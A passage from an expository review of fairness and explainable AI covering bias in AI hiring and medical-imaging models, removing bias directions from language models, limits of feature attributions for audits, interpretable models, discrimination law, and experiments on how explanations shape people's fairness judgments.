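where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the averages are 3 for White people and 1 for Black people, so b is 2. A résumé at 2.7 moves down to 2, and one at 0.8 moves up to 2. Every résumé ends up at the same point along this direction, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. The researchers applied the edit to every word and at every layer of the network.

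The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all, in settings where instructions not to discriminate had failed. In settings that had shown no bias, the edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. The loss in general ability, measured by the knowledge test MMLU, varied by model.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
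|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A cruder edit that set the direction to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

These results are stronger evidence than a probe provides, because removing the information changed the decisions. In the college experiment, removing the race direction greatly reduced the preference for candidates from Black colleges, even though Karvonen and Marks had found that direction without using any information about colleges. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to prestige or region, although the direction may also contain other things correlated with race. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and most of the prompts lacked the detailed job description that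 a real employer would include.

Removing group information does not always help. In the face photographs with half of the women's labels shrunk, the accuracy of the outlines differed by 5.5 points between men and women. Training the network to hide the person's sex increased this gap to 6.7 points, because the wrong labels were still in the training sample. Another method gave the network each person's sex during training, then had it outline everybody as if they were men, whose labels were correct. This reduced the gap to 0.5 points, but the method works only if somebody knows which group has the better labels.

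### When wrong labels harm one group or everyone

How easily a model can tell groups apart, known as their separability, determines who suffers when one group's labels are wrong. For an image x, the probability that a model learns is a weighted average over the groups:

P(recorded positive | x) = sum over groups a of P(recorded positive | x, a) × P(a | x)

where P(a | x) is the probability that the person belongs to group a, given the image. In the earlier example, 60% of the people with certain features were truly positive in both groups, and mislabelling a fifth of group B's positives did harm only if the model could tell the groups apart. Suppose now that the positives are patients with a disease and that half of those in group B carry a healthy label, so the recorded share there is 30%. If the scan says nothing about the group, the model learns the average, 45%, and misses the disease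 in everyone. Both groups are worse off, but the equal opportunity difference is zero.

When only a fifth of the people with the disease in group B are mislabelled as healthy, 48% of the group is recorded as having it. The model then misses the disease only when the scan makes it more than 83% likely that the person belongs to group B, because at 83% the expected recorded share is about 50% (0.83 × 48% + 0.17 × 60%). This helps to explain why harm appeared in the medical image experiments only when groups were easy to tell apart. How easy this was varied widely in those data. A classifier predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.64 from photographs of the retina and 0.99 from chest X-rays.

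In the face photographs, the network could tell men from women almost perfectly, and shrinking the women's labels mainly made its outlines of women less accurate. When all of the women's labels were shrunk, the gap in accuracy between men and women reached 21 points.

Group size and the choice of threshold matter too. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise dense tissue in breast X-rays. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly, and separately into random groups, which no model could tell apart. In one group at a time, they mislabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. They then set the threshold to give a 10% false positive rate in a validation sample, using either correct labels or labels with the same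 errors. Before they added errors, the true positive rate was between 91% and 92% in every group.

| Group with wrong labels | Labels used to set the threshold | True positive rate in that group | True positive rate in the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third of the images | Correct | 91% | 91% |
| Random third of the images | Wrong | 83% | 83% |
| Fujifilm scanners (3% of images) | Correct | 75% | 91% |
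| Fujifilm scanners (3% of images) | Wrong | 73% | 90–91% |
| Hologic scanners (89% of images) | Correct | 90% | 94% |
| Hologic scanners (89% of images) | Wrong | 52% | 83–84% |

Wrong labels in the small Fujifilm group did almost no harm to the other groups. When the errors affected a random third of the images, the model did worse on all groups by about the same amount, but only if the threshold was set using wrong labels. This happens because a dense scan mislabelled as negative counts as a false positive when the model classifies it correctly. Suppose a validation sample has 1,000 negative scans, of which the model wrongly flags 100, plus 100 positive scans mislabelled as negative. If the model flags 91 of the mislabelled scans, it has flagged 191 of the 1,100 recorded negatives, or 17%. To get back to 10%, the analyst has to raise the threshold, and the model then misses more positive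 scans.

An examiner who compares only the gaps between groups would miss the loss in the random groups. To find it, the examiner needs a validation sample with correct labels, and can also use that sample to set a better threshold without retraining the model.

### Tracing the bias to training data

In the image experiments, the researchers knew the cause of the harm because they had added the wrong labels themselves. The evidence about what causes bias in language models is much weaker. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo learned a preference for White names from its training text, and that later models reversed it because developers trained them further to behave as intended. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not examine training data or compare the same model before and after the further training.

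Arcuschin and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of one stage of training by comparing QwQ-32B, which had extra training in reasoning, with a related model without it. The two had the same number of unmentioned biases in loan decisions, but not the same ones, so the extra training seems to have changed which biases appeared without making the model more likely to mention them. None of the hiring studies identified the texts or training examples responsible. An examiner can therefore show that a name changes a language model's decision, and sometimes which internal direction carries the effect, without knowing where the model learned it.

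## What an explanation can and cannot establish about fairness

An examiner who changes only the name on a résumé and gets a different decision has proved that the model's output depends on the name. Judging whether the model is fair requires further evidence, much of which lies outside the model.

### What one case can prove

If changing only one attribute of a record changes even a single decision, the rule depends directly on that attribute. Proving that a rule does not depend on an attribute takes far more work. Suppose an examiner draws random pairs of records that differ only in sex, and the rule gives different decisions for a share ε of all such pairs. The chance of finding no such difference in n pairs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching a dependence that affects 1% of pairs, the examiner has to test about 300 pairs, or about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%.

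Explanations can greatly reduce the number of records an auditor needs to send. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who cannot see a model but can send records to the organisation that holds it, which returns a decision and an explanation for each one. The auditor wants to know whether a particular feature ever affects the decision. A single record is enough if the model is linear and the explanation is a counterfactual, meaning the closest record that would get the opposite decision. A linear model adds up weighted features and accepts anyone whose total reaches a pass mark.

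For example, suppose a model accepts an applicant when 3 × grade + 4 × test + 0 × age is at least 35. It rejects a 30-year-old with a grade of 2 and a test result of 1, whose total is 10. The closest record that the model would accept has a grade of 5, a test result of 5 and an age of 30. The differences between an applicant's record and the closest accepted one are always proportional to the features' weights, and here they are 3, 4 and 0. Because age does not change, the auditor knows that its weight is zero and that it affects nobody's decision.

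Other explanations help less. An anchor is a range of feature values within which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, it gives the auditor no more information than the decision itself, although in experiments typical anchors reduced the number of queries the auditor needed. For a decision tree, where the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision, the number of queries needed can grow in proportion to the size of the tree.

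The one-query result depends on strong assumptions. The auditor has to know that the model is linear, and the organisation has to answer truthfully. The counterfactual has to be the closest of all possible records, including records that no applicant could attain, but most counterfactual software excludes such records. The result covers only direct dependence, not dependence through proxies.

Explanations can also provide leads. For example, the pneumonia model gave asthmatic patients a low risk, but researchers needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to understand what that meant.

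### Four inferences that fail

Researchers often claim more for explanations than this. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types. The claims are that explanations help achieve fairness in general, allow people to report on it, trace the sources of unfairness, reduce unfairness, inform people's judgments, make decisions seem fairer, and help people apply their own ideas of fairness. Deck and colleagues found that the claims were often vague, lacked an ethical basis or overstated what the methods can do. They recommend that anyone making such a claim state which method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits.

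**Giving the sensitive attribute no importance does not make a rule fair.** The rule that accepts everyone from South and nobody from North gives group membership no importance, yet it has a 60-point gap in selection rates. Deck and colleagues found articles that treated low importance as a guarantee of demographic parity. Parity does not even require low importance, because when base rates differ, a rule may have to use the sensitive attribute to select both groups at the same rate. Inferring fairness from low importance also assumes that any differences between the groups in other features are themselves fair, for instance because they result from people's own choices.

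**An attribute's importance doesn't prove that a rule is unfair.** *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a college that uses letters of recommendation from racially biased teachers. Suppose the teachers rate students from group B 10 points lower than equally able students from group A, and the college requires a rating of 70. A student from group B who deserves 75 gets 65 and is rejected. An algorithm given each student's group can learn that students from group B get better college grades than their letters suggest, and can add the 10 points back. Changing only the group on a form now changes the score, so the rule would fail a test like Collier's, even though equally able students get equal scores.

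This correction works only if the college grades are sound. If lecturers had the same prejudice as the teachers, the algorithm would find nothing to correct.

A feature may also be important only in the explanation and not in the model being explained, a risk already seen with the copy of the Compas score. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that ProPublica overlooked this risk when it fitted a linear model to Compas scores and accused Compas of depending on race. Compas may have used only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Rudin would call such surrogate models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

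A readable rule can still be unfair. "Reject everyone from North" is easy to read, but whether it harms one group depends on who lives in North, and the rule contains no information about that. The committee that reviewed the St George's points system could read it and still saw nothing wrong.

**Explaining a model does not establish the cause in society.** Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. Suppose a hiring model deducts points for career gaps, and this accounts for the whole difference between men's and women's scores. Women might have more gaps because childcare is expensive, because employers dismissed them when they were pregnant, or because they preferred time away from work. The gaps might predict low performance ratings because skills fade or because supervisors are harsh on people who return. These causes call for different remedies,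 but any of them could produce the same model and the same explanation.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, accept that explanations can help to uncover direct discrimination or why a model performs badly for a group. In their view, explanations cannot address other questions of fairness at all, such as who has power over the system and who framed the problem it is meant to solve.

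### Why false labels stay hidden

Even a perfectly accurate explanation cannot show that the labels were wrong. Suppose 100 people from group B have the same recorded features, and a panel labeled 30 of them as qualified. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | Accurate panel | Prejudiced panel |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 30 | 50 |
| Recorded as qualified | 30 | 30 |
| Score the model learns | 30% | 30% |

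If the rest of the sample is also the same, the algorithm will produce the same model in both histories, and any explanation calculated from the model and the sample will be the same too. An examiner with no other information cannot tell which history is true, even if the organisation publishes the whole model.

Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if two models that give the same output for every input must either both have it or both lack it. Direct dependence on sex is testable in this sense, but the accuracy of the training labels is not. Accurate and false labels can produce the same model, so more queries would not show which kind was used.

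Only evidence from outside the explanation can settle whether a model is fair, as patients' medical records did for the health algorithm. An explanation of that algorithm could have shown that it relied on past costs, which might have prompted someone to look for such evidence.

### Equally accurate models and different explanations

Different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods to a neural network's prediction that one person had diabetes. A gradient method ranked a measure of family history first. SHAP ranked glucose first and counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME and integrated gradients both counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes. Integrated gradients adds up how steeply the output changes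 along a path from a reference record to the person's own. This disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, but an examiner who reports only one result should say which method produced it and what that method measures.

Equally accurate models can also differ from one another, as the additive models trained on the Compas data did in their use of race. A set of models with similar performance is called a Rashomon set. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if features are strongly correlated and equally useful, no ranking of them can match the model, stay the same when an analyst retrains the model, and put every pair of features in order all at once.

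Suppose one trained model relies more on postcode than on income, and another, trained on the same data with different random choices, relies more on income. If a ranking of the two features is the same for both models, it is wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie and leaves the features unordered.

The next table shows how often the ranking reversed between retrained models in a simulation with two correlated features. A rate of 50% means the ranking was as likely to reverse as to stay the same.

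| Correlation | No difference in true effect | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |

It is unclear how large the difference must be for the ranking to be stable. In a second simulation in the same paper, also with a correlation of 0.9, a difference of 0.2 eliminated reversals. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

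Caraker and colleagues conclude that an audit for proxies can amount to a coin toss when it examines one model and the suspected proxy is correlated with an equally important innocent feature. This is true of claims about what a training method will produce, but it matters less to someone examining a model already in use. If that model relies more on postcode than on income, this is a fact about the model that makes the decisions, even though a retrained version might behave differently. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models reduces reversals in the two features' ranking to below 1%, but the average may not describe the model that the organisation uses.

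### What the impossibility theorems prove

Feature attributions can also mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for attributions with two common properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that a person's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output. Linearity means that if a model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

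The problem arises because the average output depends on people who may be very different from the person being scored. Suppose four lending rules use only age, and the applicants are aged 25, 40 and 55 in equal numbers. Because age is the only feature, completeness means that its attribution is the person's score minus the average score.

| Rule | Score at 25 | Score at 40 | Score at 55 | Effect of one more year near 40 | Attribution of age at 40 |
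|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 20 | None | +20 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 20 | −2 | +20 |

A rule that ignores age and one that is quite sensitive to it around 40 can both produce an attribution of zero. Under rule 4, being slightly older would lower the score even though the attribution is +20.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any attribution value and any two kinds of behaviour near the person. Suppose an examiner uses only attributions to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of detecting the dependence among all models that have it, and specificity the lowest probability of clearing a model among all those that don't. The theorem is that

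sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin without looking at the model also achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

This worst-case result applies to flexible models such as neural networks, but not to linear models, which are too simple. It requires a feature with many possible values, so it covers age and income but not a field for sex with only two options. The problem also occurs in practice. On small neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the person's, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

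Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, the model's output can't change faster than its inputs. An examiner who wants a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when ten features change by up to 5% needs about 20,000 queries. For a single feature, their formula gives five. When a field has two options, two queries are enough to tell whether it affects a particular person's result.

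People who control a model can make its explanations misleading about how it works, so an examiner should not accept an organisation's own explanations as proof of fairness.

### Readable models and the cost of simplicity

Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model on every input, it could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs.

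Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. Readable models led to larger gains because they helped the researchers find and correct problems in the data. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as Compas.

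Compas requires more than 130 entries for each defendant. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. A short rule has fewer entries to get wrong, and defendants can check it themselves. Compas also ignores how serious the current charge is, and judges may not realise this. They could see such an omission in a readable model.

Making a model readable does not correct its training labels, so a three-rule model trained on arrest records will still inherit any bias in policing. Rudin's claim about fairness is only that bias is easier to detect and debate when people can read the model.

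Making a model simpler can itself cause unfairness. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) considers rules that group people who match on some features, ignore the rest, and give everyone in a group its average score. Its example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 200 applicants have the same grades, 100 from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D. Sixty people in group A and 30 in group D write strong essays. In both groups, 80% of the strong writers would graduate, compared with 40% of the others. The college has 30 places.

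| Rule | Admitted students who graduate | Places that go to group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 58% | 50% |
| Ignore essays and admit only group A | 64% | 0% |
| Draw lots among strong writers | 80% | 33% |
| Admit strong writers from group D first | 80% | 100% |

Ignoring the essays gives the college a reason to discriminate, because group membership then helps predict who will graduate. The college can raise its graduation rate from 58% to 64% by preferring group A. If it reads the essays, an applicant's group adds nothing to the prediction. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment on laws that stopped American employers from asking about criminal records, which found that the racial gap in callbacks grew after the laws took effect.

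Their main theorem is that for every rule simplified in this way, a more complex rule exists that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. In the table, the last rule improves on the first in both respects, but it does so by treating strong writers differently according to their group. Just reading the essays raises the graduation rate but lowers group D's share of places. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a more complex model will be fairer, and the college might reject the improved rule or the law might forbid it.

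The theorem also gives no minimum size for the improvement, so it is compatible with Rudin's evidence that the loss of accuracy is often small. It covers short decision trees and rule lists, but not additive models that keep every feature, because they don't group people in this way. As Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge, simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable. An organisation can train both a simple and a complex model on its own data and compare their accuracy and the gaps between groups.

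### Testing data and outcomes

Kleinberg and colleagues put less weight on reading the model. They point out that nobody can determine what a program will do in general by reading its code. But an examiner can run it on altered records, inspect its training data and check which outcome it was trained to predict. None of this is possible with a human decision-maker, who may lie about their reasons or not know them.

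Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the algorithm that scores applicants from the algorithm that trains it. People make their most important choices in training, when they select the past cases, the features and the outcome to predict. If a company trains a model to find salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, an examiner can see that choice and ask whether it was reasonable. This works only if the company has kept its data and records, so the researchers want the law to require companies to keep them.

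They argue that algorithms built with these safeguards could reduce discrimination. In a study of pre-trial release in New York, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could in principle have allowed judges to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. African-American and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most.

Researchers found the fault in the health algorithm without having to explain how the model worked, which supports this approach. But the approach depends on sound outcome data, and explanations can speed up the search for the feature causing a gap.

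### Fair reasoning apart from fair outcomes

Some researchers argue that the reasons for a decision matter even when the outcomes are equal. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants identical except for their group. A lender approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and weighs the other's income more favourably. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) likewise argues that a model can meet every constraint on its outcomes and still treat groups differently in its reasoning.

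The harm may appear only later. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a positive total, calculated as 4 × income − debt for group A and 3 × income − 2 × debt for group B. Two applicants, one from each group, both have an income of 10 and a debt of 10. Their totals are 30 and 10, so both get the loan. If their debts rise to 16, the totals become 24 and −2, and only the applicant from group A gets it. An outcome test would miss this if few people in the test sample had such large debts. Even if nobody's debts rose, the lender would still be holding group B to a harsher standard.

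*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a measure of this kind of unfairness based on feature attributions. It matches similar people from the two groups and compares their attributions. The measure has the same weaknesses as the attributions it uses, and it also requires somebody to decide which people count as similar. For example, if two students count as similar because their teachers rated them equally, the correction for biased letters would look unfair.

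A fair process and fair outcomes can also require different models. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) found in experiments that training for a fair process reduced the bias the model introduced or amplified, and also made outcomes fairer. Training for fair outcomes made the model favour disadvantaged groups to offset bias in the data. Someone who objects to any use of group membership will prefer a fair process, while someone who thinks the data understate one group's merits has a reason to accept a model that favours that group.

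### Explanations as legal evidence

Under European Union law, direct discrimination means treating members of a protected group less favourably using a criterion that refers directly to a prohibited ground, such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination uses a criterion that seems neutral but puts the group at a disadvantage. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods* (El-Sharif, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations cannot reliably show that a model does not discriminate. These explanations only approximate the model, they can be unstable, and some wrongly assume that the model's features are independent. European law also requires comparing outcomes between groups, which these explanations do not do.

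Explanations are therefore more useful for supporting a claim of discrimination than for defeating one. If changing only a person's ethnicity changes the decision, that is strong evidence that the model used a prohibited ground. In a case of indirect discrimination, an explanation can identify the apparently neutral criterion, such as district, but the claimant still needs outcome data to prove the disadvantage. A defendant can justify the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, which an explanation of the model doesn't establish.

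American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which concerns decisions based on a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which concerns practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. Burrows (2026) is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows argues that the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act apply to AI screening, and that the test under them is whether a tool measures what the job requires. An explanation can show that a hiring model relies on a feature with no obvious connection to the job, but determining whether that feature predicts good work requires evidence about employees' performance.

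The Trump administration opposes disparate impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission is one of several agencies that have stopped bringing them, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Supreme Court will review the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions case that could also affect employment law.

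Private lawsuits continue. *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim that AI tools from the software company Workday discriminate against minority job applicants. The case can proceed, but the decision does not establish that the tools discriminated. If the courts restrict disparate impact claims, evidence of direct dependence will matter more, and rules that work through proxies will be harder to challenge. A correction that uses race, like the one for biased letters, could also become legally riskier.

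American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. When Caraker and colleagues retrained a model in a simulation with two features that had a correlation of 0.9, the main reason changed for 28% of decisions. A lender can still report accurately why the model it used rejected someone, but the applicant might have received a different reason from an equally good model. Caraker and colleagues suggest giving closely correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, as a joint reason.

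## How people judge fairness when shown an explanation

A correct explanation helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion. A lender may accurately report that its model subtracts points for attending a certain college, but a loan officer who doesn't know that the college admits only women may think the penalty is about education.

Experiments on how people read explanations measure three outcomes. The first is perceived fairness, which is how fair a person feels a model or decision to be. The second is detection, which is whether the person recognises that the model treats groups differently. The third is whether the person's final decisions are fairer than they would be without the explanation. Someone can recognise that a model is biased and still follow its biased recommendations.

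### Rating a recidivism model

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 American online workers to rate predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Half saw predictions from a model trained on the Compas data. The others saw predictions from a model trained on a version of those data that the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias, which changed the model's weight for race from 0.177 to −0.036.

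Each participant judged six defendants and saw one of four types of explanation. One global type listed how strongly each feature counted, and the other listed how often people in each category had reoffended. One local type showed the changes to the defendant's record that would reverse the prediction, and the other gave the share of matching past defendants who had the predicted outcome. For two of the six defendants, changing race alone would have reversed the original model's prediction.

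Participants rated the corrected model as fairer than the original. They rated predictions as less fair when changing the defendant's race would reverse them, and this difference was larger with local explanations than with global ones. They reacted most strongly when told explicitly, in a local explanation, that a defendant of another race would have received the opposite prediction. But this happened only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of participants who considered the use of race fair or were neutral about it rated the original model no lower than the corrected one.

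The evidence for that last pattern is weaker, because it became statistically significant only after the researchers tried several ways of including participants' attitudes in the analysis. The original model also had an average confidence of only 52% in the predictions that race could reverse, so some of the low ratings may reflect doubt about a weak prediction rather than concern about race. The experiment measured only ratings, so it does not show whether anyone would have made fairer bail decisions.

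### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) measured final decisions as well as ratings. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid a bonus for correct answers. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six mistakes followed the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women.

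One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlighted words from a model that used only words relevant to the job, such as "research". A third saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband". LIME produced the highlights in both cases.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average fairness rating of 3.53 to the model that highlighted job-related words and 2.54 to the one that highlighted gendered words. The two models made identical recommendations, so the ratings do not reflect different outcomes. They may still be reasonable judgments about the process, since one model did rely on gendered words.

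Neither type of explanation made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without an explanation, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw job-related ones. They overruled both correct and wrong recommendations more often.

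Even so, the gendered highlights narrowed a gap between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors and 21.9% of the men for teachers. Gendered highlights cut this 19-point gap to 9.7 points, while job-related highlights widened it.

The gap can shrink even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes. The model misclassified three of the four women professors and none of the three men professors, a gap of 75 points. For each sex, it made six recommendations that fitted the stereotype, three right and three wrong. Suppose a participant overrules two of these six for each sex, correctly in one case and wrongly in the other. The participant now misclassifies two of the four women professors and one of the three men professors, so the gap falls to 17 points. There are still six mistakes in total, but they now include one man professor and one woman teacher.

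### A protected feature and its proxy

Both of Schoeffer and colleagues' models were biased in line with gender stereotypes, but only one set of highlights made the link to gender obvious. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether people notice bias that works through a proxy. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model trained to be biased against women. Some participants saw profiles that listed the applicant's gender, while others saw profiles that listed the applicant's university instead. In the second case, the model counted attending a women's college against the applicant.

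Each participant judged ten applicants, learned that the model was biased, and then judged ten more. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. Throughout, some participants saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, and others saw only the prediction.

The researchers measured the fairness of final decisions by dividing women's acceptance rate by men's, as in the four-fifths rule. The model alone accepted 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.67. The table shows how each change affected participants' responses. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

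| Profile lists | What changed | Fairness rating of the model (1 to 5) | Women's acceptance rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Explanation added | −0.89 | −13 points | −0.13 |
| University | Explanation added | (+0.11) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| University | Bias and proxy disclosed, no explanation | −0.42 | (+8 points) | (+0.06) |
| University | Bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.43 | +7 points | +0.10 |
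| University | Bias and proxy disclosed, with explanation | −0.66 | +10 points | +0.16 |

People accepted fewer women whether the explanation displayed gender or a women's college, but they recognised the bias only when it displayed gender. Some participants adopted the model's bias in their written comments, for example by saying that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Other participants, who had no chart, judged colleges by whether they had heard of them.

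Explanations raised participants' accuracy by 4 points when the profile listed gender and by 2 when it listed university. But the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records so that women appeared to repay late more often. They built this link into their measure of accuracy, so participants could become more accurate by copying the bias.

### Why the experiments disagree

Displaying gender made people rate the model as less fair in both experiments. It narrowed a gap in their decisions in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment but widened one in Goyal and colleagues'.

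Differences between the tasks may explain this. Someone reading a biography can form an opinion about the person's job without the model, and the gendered highlights were plainly a poor reason for the recommendation. Loan applicants' profiles contained only a few facts, and few people have much experience predicting repayment. Gender was also just one bar among several for sensible factors, so a participant could add up the bars and find a reason to reject the applicant. The studies also measured different gaps, one in error rates and the other in acceptance rates. Neither study varied these conditions, so this explanation is untested.

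Studies of whether explanations make people's decisions more accurate conflict in a similar way. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that people made better decisions with explanations in some experiments, but that they may only have trusted the AI more. If a model is right 80% of the time, a person who starts to follow it in every case will also be right 80% of the time, without learning to recognise any of its mistakes. Experiments therefore have to count separately how often people overrule right and wrong recommendations. Results may also conflict because participants do not always read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers had wrongly assumed participants would read all of them in detail.

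### Accurate information that hides bias

An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

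The researchers showed eight candidates to 83 participants. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that university computer scientists had developed the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and test scores and the true results of similar candidates. None of the additions revealed that the model used only race and gender.

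The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Participants in that group were following the model in 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% in the others. They also reported more trust in the model than the group with the least information. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. Ratings of racial fairness rose with the added information, but differences in ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics were not statistically significant.

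### Showing the bias itself

Explanations can also show differences between groups directly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart of a model's racial bias, with a bar for each feature's contribution. Their 48 participants made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and charts. On average, a participant's accuracy differed between racial groups by 26.6 points when they decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both. The researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

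The design does not support this conclusion, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The gap in accuracy between races tends to be larger by chance when it is calculated from fewer decisions, and the researchers measured only its size, so chance gaps in opposite directions could not cancel out. If an unbiased person is right 60% of the time, about the accuracy in this experiment, the expected gap is about 27 points with four decisions for each race, 19 with eight and 14 with sixteen. The observed gaps were no larger than these. The researchers report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but the decline they observed is about what chance alone would produce. They also generated the charts at random, so the charts could not have helped anyone correct a particular recommendation.

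A dashboard that compares outcomes can help people find a disadvantaged group. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave one to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed how often an algorithm suggested vacancies to people in different groups, along with three other measures of fairness. After a short tutorial, 42 of the 70 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong.

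Participants who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to succeed, but those who understood the fairness measures better were not. The dashboard showed each group's scores, so participants could pick the group with the worst score without knowing what the scores meant. The median result on a test of understanding was only 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards.

### Can training or disclosure solve the problem?

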